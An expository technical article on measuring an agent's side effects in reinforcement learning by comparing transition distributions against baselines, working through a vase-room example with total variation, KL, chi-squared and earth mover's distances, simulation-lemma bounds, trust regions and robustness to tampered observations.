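# Measuring an agent's effect on the future by comparing transition distributions

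## Transition distributions, baselines and distances between distributions

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, an agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The environment is everything those actions can affect. An action usually makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, without determining which one occurs. The list of possible next outcomes with their probabilities is called a transition distribution. One way to measure an agent's effect on the world is to compute the distance between the transition distribution that follows its action and the one that follows some default, such as standing still.

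AI safety researchers want to measure an agent's effect on the future because of side effects, which are changes the agent makes that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an example that later papers reuse. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and listing them all is impractical. Penalising "change to the environment" in general would avoid the need for a list, but the designer would then have to define change, which is harder.

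### The Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts. The first two are a set of states, each describing the environment at one moment in whatever detail the designer has chosen, and a set of actions. A transition function gives $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ determines the agent's reward at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, scales down the reward of each later step. An initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state.

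At each step the agent observes the state $s$, picks an action $a$ and collects the reward, and the environment moves to a next state drawn from $P(\cdot|s,a)$. The process is called Markov because this distribution depends only on the current state and action. If something from the past matters, such as a crack the vase got last week, the designer has to include it in the state.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's probabilities of choosing each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. Averaging over those choices gives the policy a transition distribution of its own,

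$$P_\pi(s'|s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a),$$

so one can compare whole policies in a given state as well as single actions. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest value, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,\ s_0=s\Big].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the textbook's simplest example, the agent walks around a grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A goal $d$ steps away is worth $\gamma^d$, so the best policy takes the shortest path. If a vase is on that path, the best policy goes through it, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

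A simpler version of the room example fits in a small table. The state records only whether the vase is intact, moved or broken, and the vase is currently intact. The robot can stand still, which is the no-op (an action that stands for doing nothing), or cross the room by one of two routes. On route A it may nudge the vase aside, and on route B it squeezes past and either misses the vase or smashes it. Even if the robot stands still, there is a 2% chance that a cat in the room breaks the vase.

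| Action | Intact | Moved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each row is one transition distribution. They cover a single step, and an agent's life has many, so researchers also use a distribution that covers the whole run. The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each pair of state and action:

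$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Summing over actions gives the occupancy of each state. Suppose the robot stands still forever, the cat stays, and a broken vase remains broken. With $\gamma=0.9$, the occupancy of "intact" is $0.1/(1-0.9\times0.98)$, or about 0.85, and that of "broken" is about 0.15.

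The occupancy measure is useful because a policy's value, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)$, equals the average of $r(s,a)$ over states and actions drawn from $\mu_\pi$ (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward function $r(s,a)$, including one the designer intended but failed to specify.

### Why an effect needs a baseline

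An agent's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The baseline represents what would have happened otherwise, and it can be a state, a distribution or a policy. Suppose the robot takes route A, which carries a 5% chance of breaking the vase, and the vase ends up broken. The 5% by itself doesn't show whether the robot was responsible, because the vase had a 2% chance of breaking anyway.

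Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the measure of deviation from it as two separate design choices. They combine the two in an impact penalty, a term that the designer subtracts from the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation, and $\beta$ is the reward subtracted per unit of deviation. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

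Four baselines matter here. The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state, or distribution over states, that the environment would have reached by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing. A trusted-policy baseline is the behaviour of a policy that people already find acceptable.

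The starting state is a simple baseline but mostly the wrong one. In the vase room, the starting state is "intact" with probability 1, so even a robot that stands still deviates from it whenever the cat breaks the vase. Amodei and colleagues call this approach "very naive", since an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to resist changes made by nature and by people.

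Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the two inaction baselines as distributions, $T(s_t|s_0,\pi_{\text{inaction}})$ and $T(s_t|s_{t-1},\pi_{\text{inaction}})$, where the inaction policy always picks the no-op. The first, called the inaction baseline, conditions on the starting state, and the second, the stepwise baseline, conditions on the previous state. At the robot's first step the two are the same, so the no-op row of the table gives both. They can differ from the second step on. Suppose the robot smashes the vase at step one and stands still at step two. Under the inaction baseline the vase is still whole with probability $0.98^2$, about 0.96, so the robot's world stays far from the baseline step after step. The stepwise baseline starts from the room as the robot left it, with the vase broken, so the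 deviation at step two is zero. The robot is therefore penalized for the vase once under the stepwise baseline but at every step under the inaction baseline, which gives it quite different incentives.

A baseline in which the agent does nothing also depends on what "nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues take the no-op to have the same effect as the agent being off for that step. That is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Amodei and colleagues point out that for a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly ceasing to act may be "anything but passive". Lindner and colleagues add the case of a car on a highway, where doing nothing for a while probably ends in a crash. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish a world in which the agent is present but idle from one in which nobody ever deployed it, since a machine's mere presence can change what happens around it. In the vase room, for example, the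 idle robot may be the reason the cat is nervous.

A trusted policy avoids some of this, because it need not be passive. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting from a policy that is known to be safe but does the job poorly, and improving it from there. Laidlaw and colleagues measure from a "base policy", which in their traffic simulator is an autonomous-vehicle policy based on a common model of how people drive. But somebody has to supply the trusted policy, and for a new task there may not be one.

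### Four ways to measure the difference

Let $P$ be the distribution after the agent's action and $Q$ the baseline. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to measure how much two distributions differ. Research on agents' effects mostly uses four of them. All four are zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same and positive otherwise, but they differ in most other respects.

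Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It has three equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_s|P(s)-Q(s)|=\min\,\Pr(X\neq Y).$$

Take route A against the no-op. In the event form, one searches for the event on which they disagree most. That event is "the vase is still intact", with probability 0.98 under one and 0.90 under the other, so the distance is 0.08. The half-sum form adds up the gaps state by state, $0.08+0.05+0.03=0.16$, and halves the total, because every bit of probability that leaves one state turns up in another and would otherwise count twice. (Some authors skip the halving, as Gibbs and Su warn, and their figures come out twice as large.)

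A coupling runs the two worlds side by side so that one draw, $X$, follows $P$ and the other, $Y$, follows $Q$, but the two draws can be correlated. If the no-op and route-A worlds run independently, they end in different states 11.7% of the time. The coupling that makes them agree most often keeps both vases intact with probability 0.90 and breaks both with probability 0.02. In the remaining 0.08, the no-op vase is intact while the other is moved (0.05) or broken (0.03). No coupling can make the probability of different outcomes lower than 0.08, which is the total variation distance again. On this reading, the distance is the smallest chance that the robot's action changed the outcome.

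KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler and also known as relative entropy, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It can be thought of as surprise: the average evidence against $Q$ that a person who expects $Q$ gains from each observation when the outcomes come from $P$. If $P$ allows a state that $Q$ rules out, the divergence is infinite, because seeing that state once proves $Q$ wrong. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

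Gibbs and Su give an example of two distributions over ten states that have the same total variation distance from uniform but different KL divergences. The first puts 0.6 on one state and 0.1 on each of four others. The second puts 0.2 on each of five states. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from uniform are 1.075 and 0.693 nats, respectively, because KL is larger when the excess probability is concentrated on one state.

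Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities itself, without the logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s\frac{(P(s)-Q(s))^2}{Q(s)}.$$

Dividing by $Q(s)$ makes even a small shift in probability add a lot to chi-squared wherever the baseline probability is tiny. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand steps under the baseline and once in twenty under the agent adds about 0.15 to the KL sum, after allowing for the loss of probability elsewhere, and about 2.4 to chi-squared. Like KL, chi-squared depends on the order of its arguments. That order varies between papers, so it is worth checking before comparing their numbers.

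The earth mover's distance, which mathematicians call Wasserstein-1, starts from a different place. It requires the designer to say first how far apart any two states are. Then picture $Q$ as heaps of earth, one on each state, and $P$ as the heaps one wants. The distance is the least total cost of moving the earth, where shifting an amount $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $m\times d$. In symbols it is the coupling form again with a distance in place of a mere difference:

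$$W(P,Q)=\min\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)],$$

where the minimum runs over all couplings. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) uses a close relative, Wasserstein-2, which squares the distances before averaging and takes a square root at the end, and contrasts its "geometric displacement" with the "distributional surprise" of KL.

The table lists the properties that matter most when choosing between the four. The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability.

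| | Symmetric | Range | When the supports share no state | Needs a distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | 0 to 1 | 1 | No |
| KL | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite | No |
| Chi-squared | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite | No |
| Earth mover's | Yes | 0 to the largest distance between two states | Finite if that largest distance is; grows with the gap between the supports | Yes |

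The column on separate supports matters most in a deterministic environment, where each action leads to one state for certain. Any action that changes the next state, however slightly, then has a total variation distance of 1 from the baseline and infinite KL and chi-squared divergences. By these three measures, a robot that shifts a vase by a millimetre gets the same score as one that burns the house down. The earth mover's distance still separates small changes from large ones, because between two certain outcomes it equals the distance between the two states.

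Total variation is a special case of the earth mover's distance. If the distance between any two different states is 1, the earth mover's distance equals the total variation, a fact that *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses in a proof. So choosing total variation is still a judgment about how much changes matter, because it treats them all as equally important. Gibbs and Su show that when the designer's distances vary, the earth mover's distance on a finite set of states is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two different states, and at most the total variation times the largest.

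### What coarser descriptions do, and Pinsker's inequality

Amodei and colleagues warned that the choice of state description and distance could decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The data-processing inequality gives part of this worry a precise form. Suppose somebody passes the state through a procedure, which can involve chance but has to be the same whichever distribution the state came from. The procedure might blur the state, drop a detail or merge two states into one. Let $P'$ and $Q'$ be the distributions of what comes out. Then

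$$D(P'\,\|\,Q')\le D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

for total variation, KL and chi-squared alike. Processing can hide a difference but it cannot create one.

Merging "intact" and "moved" into a single state, "not broken", gives (0.98, 0.02) for the no-op and (0.95, 0.05) for route A. The total variation between them falls from 0.08 to 0.03, and their KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.016 nats. Route B keeps its total variation of 0.08 and its KL divergence of 0.084 nats, since it never moves the vase. This merger suits someone who cares only about breakage. Merging "moved" and "broken" into "disturbed" instead gives (0.90, 0.10) for both routes. No measure can then tell the routes apart, because "disturbed" does not distinguish a moved vase from a broken one.

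The inequality also implies that adding detail to the state never lowers these three numbers. If the state includes every air current in the room, a robot that lifts an arm ends up far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues note that in environments highly sensitive to small disturbances, every action incurs a strong penalty and the agent does best by doing nothing.

The earth mover's distance has no such guarantee. If a cautious designer sets the distance between the merged state "disturbed" and "intact" to 1, route A's score rises from 0.035 to 0.08, even though the description is coarser. The inequality holds for this distance only when the processing never increases the distance between two states.

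Pinsker's inequality connects two of the measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on KL, which is an average log-ratio, into a bound on how much the probability of any event can change. If KL is below 0.02 nats, no event's probability changes by more than 0.1. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026), a paper on algorithms that check properties of unknown distributions, adds that Pinsker's bound is itself at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1+\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q))}$. For route B against the no-op, total variation is 0.08, Pinsker's bound is 0.21 and the $\chi^2$ bound is 0.38, so both bounds are loose. Once KL reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, and total variation can never exceed 1.

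A small KL or chi-squared divergence guarantees a small total variation, but in general a small total variation does not guarantee that either divergence is small. Suppose an action moves the vase with probability one in a million and the no-op never moves it. The total variation can then be as small as one in a million, while KL is infinite. These inequalities apply to one pair of distributions at a time and don't describe how a difference grows over many steps.

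### The vase, scored four ways

Suppose the distance between "intact" and "moved" is 0.1, and "broken" is at distance 1 from both. These are the scores against the no-op.

| Measure | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Earth mover's | 0.035 | 0.08 |
| KL, action against no-op | Infinite | 0.084 |
| KL, no-op against action | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Chi-squared, action against no-op | Infinite | 0.33 |

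Most people would prefer that a robot take route A, because it leaves the vase intact as often as route B and breaks it half as often. Only the earth mover's distance ranks route A as better.

Total variation is 0.08 for both routes, because each moves 0.08 of probability out of "intact" and the measure does not depend on where that probability goes. If a fair coin decides whether the robot stands still or acts, someone who sees only the vase afterwards can guess which happened with a success rate of at most 54% on either route. Total variation therefore measures how detectable the action is from its result. This is worth measuring, but it does not reflect how much the change matters.

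KL and chi-squared do worse here as measures of damage. Both put route A infinitely far from doing nothing, because route A sometimes moves the vase and the no-op never does. If the vase had a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving by itself under the no-op, route A's KL divergence would be 0.17 nats and its chi-squared divergence about 2.5. With a one-in-a-million chance, they would be 0.51 nats and about 2,500. Route B's scores barely change in either case. Route A's scores therefore depend almost entirely on how small a probability the model assigns to a harmless event.

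Swapping the arguments of KL removes the infinity, but route A still scores worse. Changing the baseline helps more. A trusted policy that stands still half the time and takes route A the other half gives (0.94, 0.025, 0.035). The KL divergence from this baseline is 0.013 nats for route A and 0.066 for route B, so route A now scores better, as it should, because the baseline sometimes moves a vase too. In some situations, though, a huge score for anything new is desirable. If the third state were "the building is on fire" and the baseline never set fire to buildings, an infinite penalty would seem reasonable.

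Still, the trouble is not specific to these numbers. Total variation, KL and chi-squared all belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s Q(s)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The function is $|x-1|/2$ for total variation, $x\log x$ for KL and $(x-1)^2$ for chi-squared. The formula contains probabilities and no information about what the states are, so renaming the states changes nothing. Imagine a second room with an unbreakable vase, where the cat moves it 2% of the time and route B moves it 10% of the time. Total variation, KL and chi-squared for route B are exactly as before: 0.08, 0.084 and 0.33. The earth mover's distance drops from 0.08 to 0.008. No cleverer choice of $f$ would have helped.

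None of the four measures distinguishes harm from help, either. An action that steadies the vase so that it cannot break gives (1, 0, 0), and one that doubles the risk of breakage gives (0.96, 0, 0.04). Both have a total variation and an earth mover's distance of 0.02 from the no-op, and their chi-squared divergences are equal. KL is 0.020 nats for steadying the vase and 0.008 for doubling the risk, so a KL penalty would penalize the helpful action two and a half times as much. Lindner and colleagues say of impact penalties in general that impact can be negative, neutral or positive, and that telling these apart requires some notion of value.

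The earth mover's distance did well on the two routes because the designer built in a value judgement, that moving a vase is a tenth as bad as breaking it. If we score damage as 0 for intact, 0.1 for moved and 1 for broken, expected damage rises by 0.035 under route A and by 0.08 under route B, the same values as the earth mover's distances. Distances between three states are easy to set by hand, but a real office has far too many pairs of states to judge one by one. The result also depends on these judgements. If the distance between "intact" and "moved" were 0.9 instead of 0.1, route A would score 0.075, and the two routes would look almost equally bad again.

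## How a one-step distance limits later behaviour and value

The scores in the vase room cover a single step. But a robot that adds 1% to the risk of an accident may add it at every step, and people usually care about the total. Several bounds relate a one-step distance to later behaviour, starting from a single state.

### One state and the Dobrushin coefficient

In the vase room, both routes are at a total variation distance of 0.08 from the no-op, and they are 0.05 from each other. The largest of these distances, 0.08, is the Dobrushin coefficient of the room's current state, after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin. In general,

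$$\eta(s)=\max_{a,a'}\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s,a')\big).$$

This distance is the most that the agent's choice of action can change the probability of any event at the next step. It is 0 when the choice has no effect on the probabilities of the next state, and 1 when two of the available actions never lead to the same next state.

The coefficient also covers policies that choose at random. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

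$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P_\pi(\cdot|s),P_{\pi'}(\cdot|s)\big)\le\eta(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The proof couples the two policies' action choices so that they agree as often as possible, which means they disagree with probability $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')$. When the actions agree, both policies get the same next state. When the actions disagree, the proof couples the next states in the same way, so they differ with probability at most $\eta(s)$. Overall, the next states differ with probability at most $\eta(s)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')$. The total variation between the two next-state distributions is the smallest such probability over all couplings, so it is also at most $\eta(s)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')$.

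Suppose one policy always stands still and another stands still half the time and takes route B the other half. Their action choices are 0.5 apart, so the bound is $0.08\times0.5=0.04$. Their next-state distributions, (0.98, 0, 0.02) and (0.94, 0, 0.06), are exactly 0.04 apart. The bound is looser when one policy always takes route B and the other takes routes A and B equally often. It is still 0.04, but the true distance is 0.025, because the next-state distributions for the two routes are closer together than those for the pair of actions that differ most.

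Dobrushin showed in 1956 that comparing single inputs is enough to find the worst case, as *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) recounts. No pair of randomised policies can do worse than the worst pair of actions. The same number works for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence, by a theorem in *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014). It sharpens the data-processing inequality, which says only that going from actions to next states can't increase a divergence. The always-still policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the half-and-half policy. The theorem limits the divergence between their next states to 0.055 nats, and the true figure is 0.019. (Names vary here. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) uses "Dobrushin coefficient" for one minus this quantity, so that a high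 number there means the actions hardly matter.)

The coefficient also limits how much one choice of action can affect value. A lemma in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) implies that the expected value of the next state varies across actions by at most $\eta(s)$ times the difference in value between the best and worst states. If an intact or moved vase is worth 10 and a broken one 0, the expected next-state value is 9.8 for the no-op, 9.5 for A and 9.0 for B. The spread is 0.8, which equals the limit of 0.08 times 10.

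*Doeblin Curves* (2026) points out that the coefficient is often 1. When it is 1, it gives no tighter bound than the data-processing inequality. In a deterministic environment, the coefficient is 1 wherever two actions lead to different states.

### From one step to a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of a run: every state and action in order. Suppose an agent and its baseline start in the same state, and that at step $t$, given the same history so far, the distributions of what comes next differ by at most $\varepsilon_t$ in total variation. Then over $T$ steps the distributions of whole trajectories differ by at most

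$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

At 0.01 per step over 100 steps, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 0.63.

A coupling argument also proves this. We run the agent's world and the baseline world side by side and, as long as their histories match, couple the next step so that it matches as often as possible, which happens with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$. The chance that the two worlds still match after $T$ steps is then at least the product of these factors, so the chance that they have diverged is at most one minus the product. The proof uses the one-step limit only on histories that the two worlds share, so the agent can do anything after they diverge without affecting the bound.

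The bound is exact in some cases. If the baseline never moves the vase and the agent moves it with probability 0.01 at each step, the probability that nobody has moved the vase after 100 steps is 1 under the baseline and 0.37 under the agent, a difference of 0.63.

The bound can also be much too large. For 100 flips of a fair coin and 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, each flip differs by 0.01, so the bound is again 0.63. But the true distance between the two sets of flips is only about 0.08, because the biased coin adds one head on average and the number of heads already varies by about five from run to run. KL divergence gives a tighter bound here because it adds up along a trajectory. Each flip contributes about 0.0002 nats, for a total of 0.02, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by 0.1. In the moving-vase example, however, the KL divergence of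 the agent from the baseline is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. Over many steps, total variation is therefore better for new events and KL for small changes to events that were already random.

The vase room falls in between if the record includes only the vase's state at each step, not the robot's actions. In one case the robot stands still, and in the other it takes route B half the time while the vase is intact. If a broken vase stays broken, the next-state distributions differ by 0.04 per step, so the bound for the record of states after 20 steps is 0.56. The true distance is 0.38. The bound is loose partly because the two cases can no longer diverge once the vase has broken in both.

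If the environment recovers from disturbances, the distributions of the state at any one moment can stay closer together than the distributions of whole trajectories. Suppose each step under the baseline policy shrinks the difference between two state distributions to at most $\alpha$ times its size, where $\alpha < 1$ is the Dobrushin coefficient of the map from states to next states. If each step also adds at most $\varepsilon$, the difference never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this limit is 0.02, however long the run. A caretaker who keeps replacing broken vases could make an environment like this. The trajectory distributions may still be 0.63 apart after 100 steps, because a trajectory includes every breakage and the current state doesn't.

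Small changes can spread in software agents. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of a language-model agent's earlier written reasoning while it worked, but kept its actions and their results. The amount of text the agent then processed did not change in proportion to the deletion, because a missing passage could change the next action and therefore what the agent saw next. Deleting all of the reasoning did not always give the shortest run. The study measured amounts of text rather than distances between distributions, so it doesn't test the bound. But it gives a reason not to equate divergence with damage, because with Wang and colleagues' preferred method of choosing what to delete, the average score on 260 tasks rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718.

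### The simulation lemma

To turn a distance into a loss of value, one needs to know how much reward is at stake. Kearns and Singh introduced a bound of this kind in 2002, now known as the simulation lemma, to work out how wrong an agent's value estimates could be if its model of the environment was slightly wrong. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves a convenient form of it. Suppose two processes start in the same state, and at every history their joint distributions over the next action and next state differ by at most $\kappa$ in total variation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

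$$|V-V'|\le\frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof switches the baseline process to the agent's distributions one step at a time. This gives a series of processes that starts with the baseline, followed by one that uses the agent's distributions at the first step, then one that uses them at the first two steps, and so on. Each process differs from the previous one only at a single step $t$. The reward at that step plus the discounted rewards after it total between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\kappa$ of probability changes the expected total by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting back to the start multiplies this bound by $\gamma^t$, and summing over all steps gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

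Oberman gives an example with $\kappa=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The bound is $0.05/0.01=5$, and the highest possible value is 10. So a process that differs from the baseline by 5% at each step could lose half of the highest possible value without violating the bound.

The real worst case is less bad. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets every step misplace a fresh $\kappa$ of probability, even when the steps before it have already misplaced all there was. They track instead how much the two state distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\kappa)^t$ after $t$ steps. For one policy in two environments with the same rewards, this gives

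$$|V-V'|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit falls to 3.1. If the actions can differ too, the reward may change at the first step, and the same argument gives a limit of 3.4.

This bound can't be improved without more information about the environment, because Lobel and Parr give an example where the loss equals the bound. The example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the original environment both states last forever, but in the altered one the good state turns into the bad one with probability $\kappa$ per step. The value of starting in the good state is 10 in the original environment and 6.9 in the altered one. An example would be a vase that never breaks by itself, in a room with a robot that has a 5% chance of breaking it at each step.

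| $\gamma$ | $\kappa$ | Highest possible value | $\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 500 | 83.2 |

The last column applies to one policy in two environments with the same rewards. The simple form works well when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$. Once $\kappa$ reaches $1-\gamma$, the simple form allows the loss of all value, which was always possible, so it gives no information. The exact bound always rules out a total loss, but it is still a weak guarantee when it allows a loss of 83 out of 100.

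These figures compare the value of one policy in two environments. An agent that plans in a wrong model may also pick the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that its loss, compared with the best policy for the real environment, is at most twice the bound, or 6.2 out of 10 in the example.

The dependence on the horizon remains with the earth mover's distance. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) bounds the part of an agent's extra loss after deployment that comes from changes in the environment. For runs of $H$ steps, the bound includes the earth mover's distance between the old and new transition distributions, multiplied by $H^2$, so a run ten times as long makes that term a hundred times as large.

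### Trust regions in training

Total variation bounds have been used most widely in training algorithms. A trainer collects data with the current policy and uses that data to choose a better one. But the new policy will visit other states, which the data may cover poorly. A trust region in effect treats the old policy as the baseline and limits how far the new policy can move from it before the trainer collects fresh data.

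Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived their limit from the largest total variation between the old and new action choices in any state. One of their proofs is a coupling argument like those above. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the largest distance with an average over the states that the old policy visits. With $d^\pi$ for the occupancy of states under policy $\pi$, their lemma reads

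$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi'},d^{\pi})\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi'(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|s))\big].$$

A different action at one step can change the states at all later steps, which is where the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ comes from.

Suppose that in the vase room the old policy stands still, and the new policy takes route B half the time while the vase is intact. With $\gamma=0.9$, the old policy spends 0.85 of its discounted time with the vase intact, so the bound is $9\times0.85\times0.5\approx3.8$. This is uninformative, because total variation can't exceed 1. But actions affect future states only through the next state, so we can tighten the bound by multiplying the distance in each state by the Dobrushin coefficient $\eta(s)$. The bound is then $9\times0.85\times0.04\approx0.31$, compared with a true shift of 0.20. Calculating this tighter bound requires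 the transition distributions, which a trainer usually doesn't know.

The limit on visited states leads to a limit on value. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ now and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate the 2017 result, a special case of which is

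$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}[A^\pi(s,a)]-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[\mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi)].$$

Here $J$ is the expected value at the start, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any state. The trainer can estimate the first term from the data it has. The second term accounts for the lack of data from the new policy. Because $\epsilon$ also shrinks as the policies get closer, the second term shrinks with the square of the step size, while the first shrinks only in proportion to it. A small enough step in a good direction is therefore sure to increase $J$.

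The 2015 algorithm limits the average KL divergence between the policies, and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows how Pinsker's inequality converts this to a limit on total variation. If the KL limit is 0.01 nats, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the second term comes to 140. The value can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at a step size that would be quite ordinary in practice. Schulman and colleagues knew that their theory was too cautious to follow literally, and replaced the penalty it called for with a fixed limit to allow larger updates.

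The bound is still used to justify keeping updates small. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it to design training methods for language models, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) does the same for language-model agents. Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted policy as the baseline and penalise the shift in visited states directly, rather than penalising changes in action choices.

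### Tampered observations

The same mathematics applies when an attacker interferes with what an agent sees. Suppose the attacker can change each sensor reading by a small amount but can't change the environment. The transition distributions stay the same, and only the agent's choices change, because it acts on the false readings. The attacked agent is therefore equivalent to another policy in the same environment, so any bound on the difference in value between two policies also limits how much value the agent can lose to the attack.

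Zhang and colleagues used this in 2020 to train agents that resist such attacks. Their bound is a constant times the largest total variation, over all states, between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. Andam and colleagues report that the constant was wrong and should be $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the corrected constant is 200, while the original formula gives 182. The correction hardly matters in practice, but the original bound was slightly tighter than its proof justified. If rewards are never negative, Oberman's form of the simulation lemma gives a constant of 100.

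Adding the total variation to the training objective as a penalty trains the agent to choose much the same actions for all readings near the true one. This penalty, or regulariser, is called SA-Reg. Among the alternatives, Radial trains the agent against a pessimistic estimate of how an attack would change its actions, and WocaR-RL favours actions that would still turn out well under attack. Andam and colleagues prove bounds that contain the Radial or WocaR-RL term plus the SA-Reg penalty, which suggests combining SA-Reg with either method. They also propose a family of methods called RaC, which automatically adjust the penalty's weight during training and raise it when the estimated loss under attack is too large.

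They tested all of these methods on three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers of three types. The table gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging type of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
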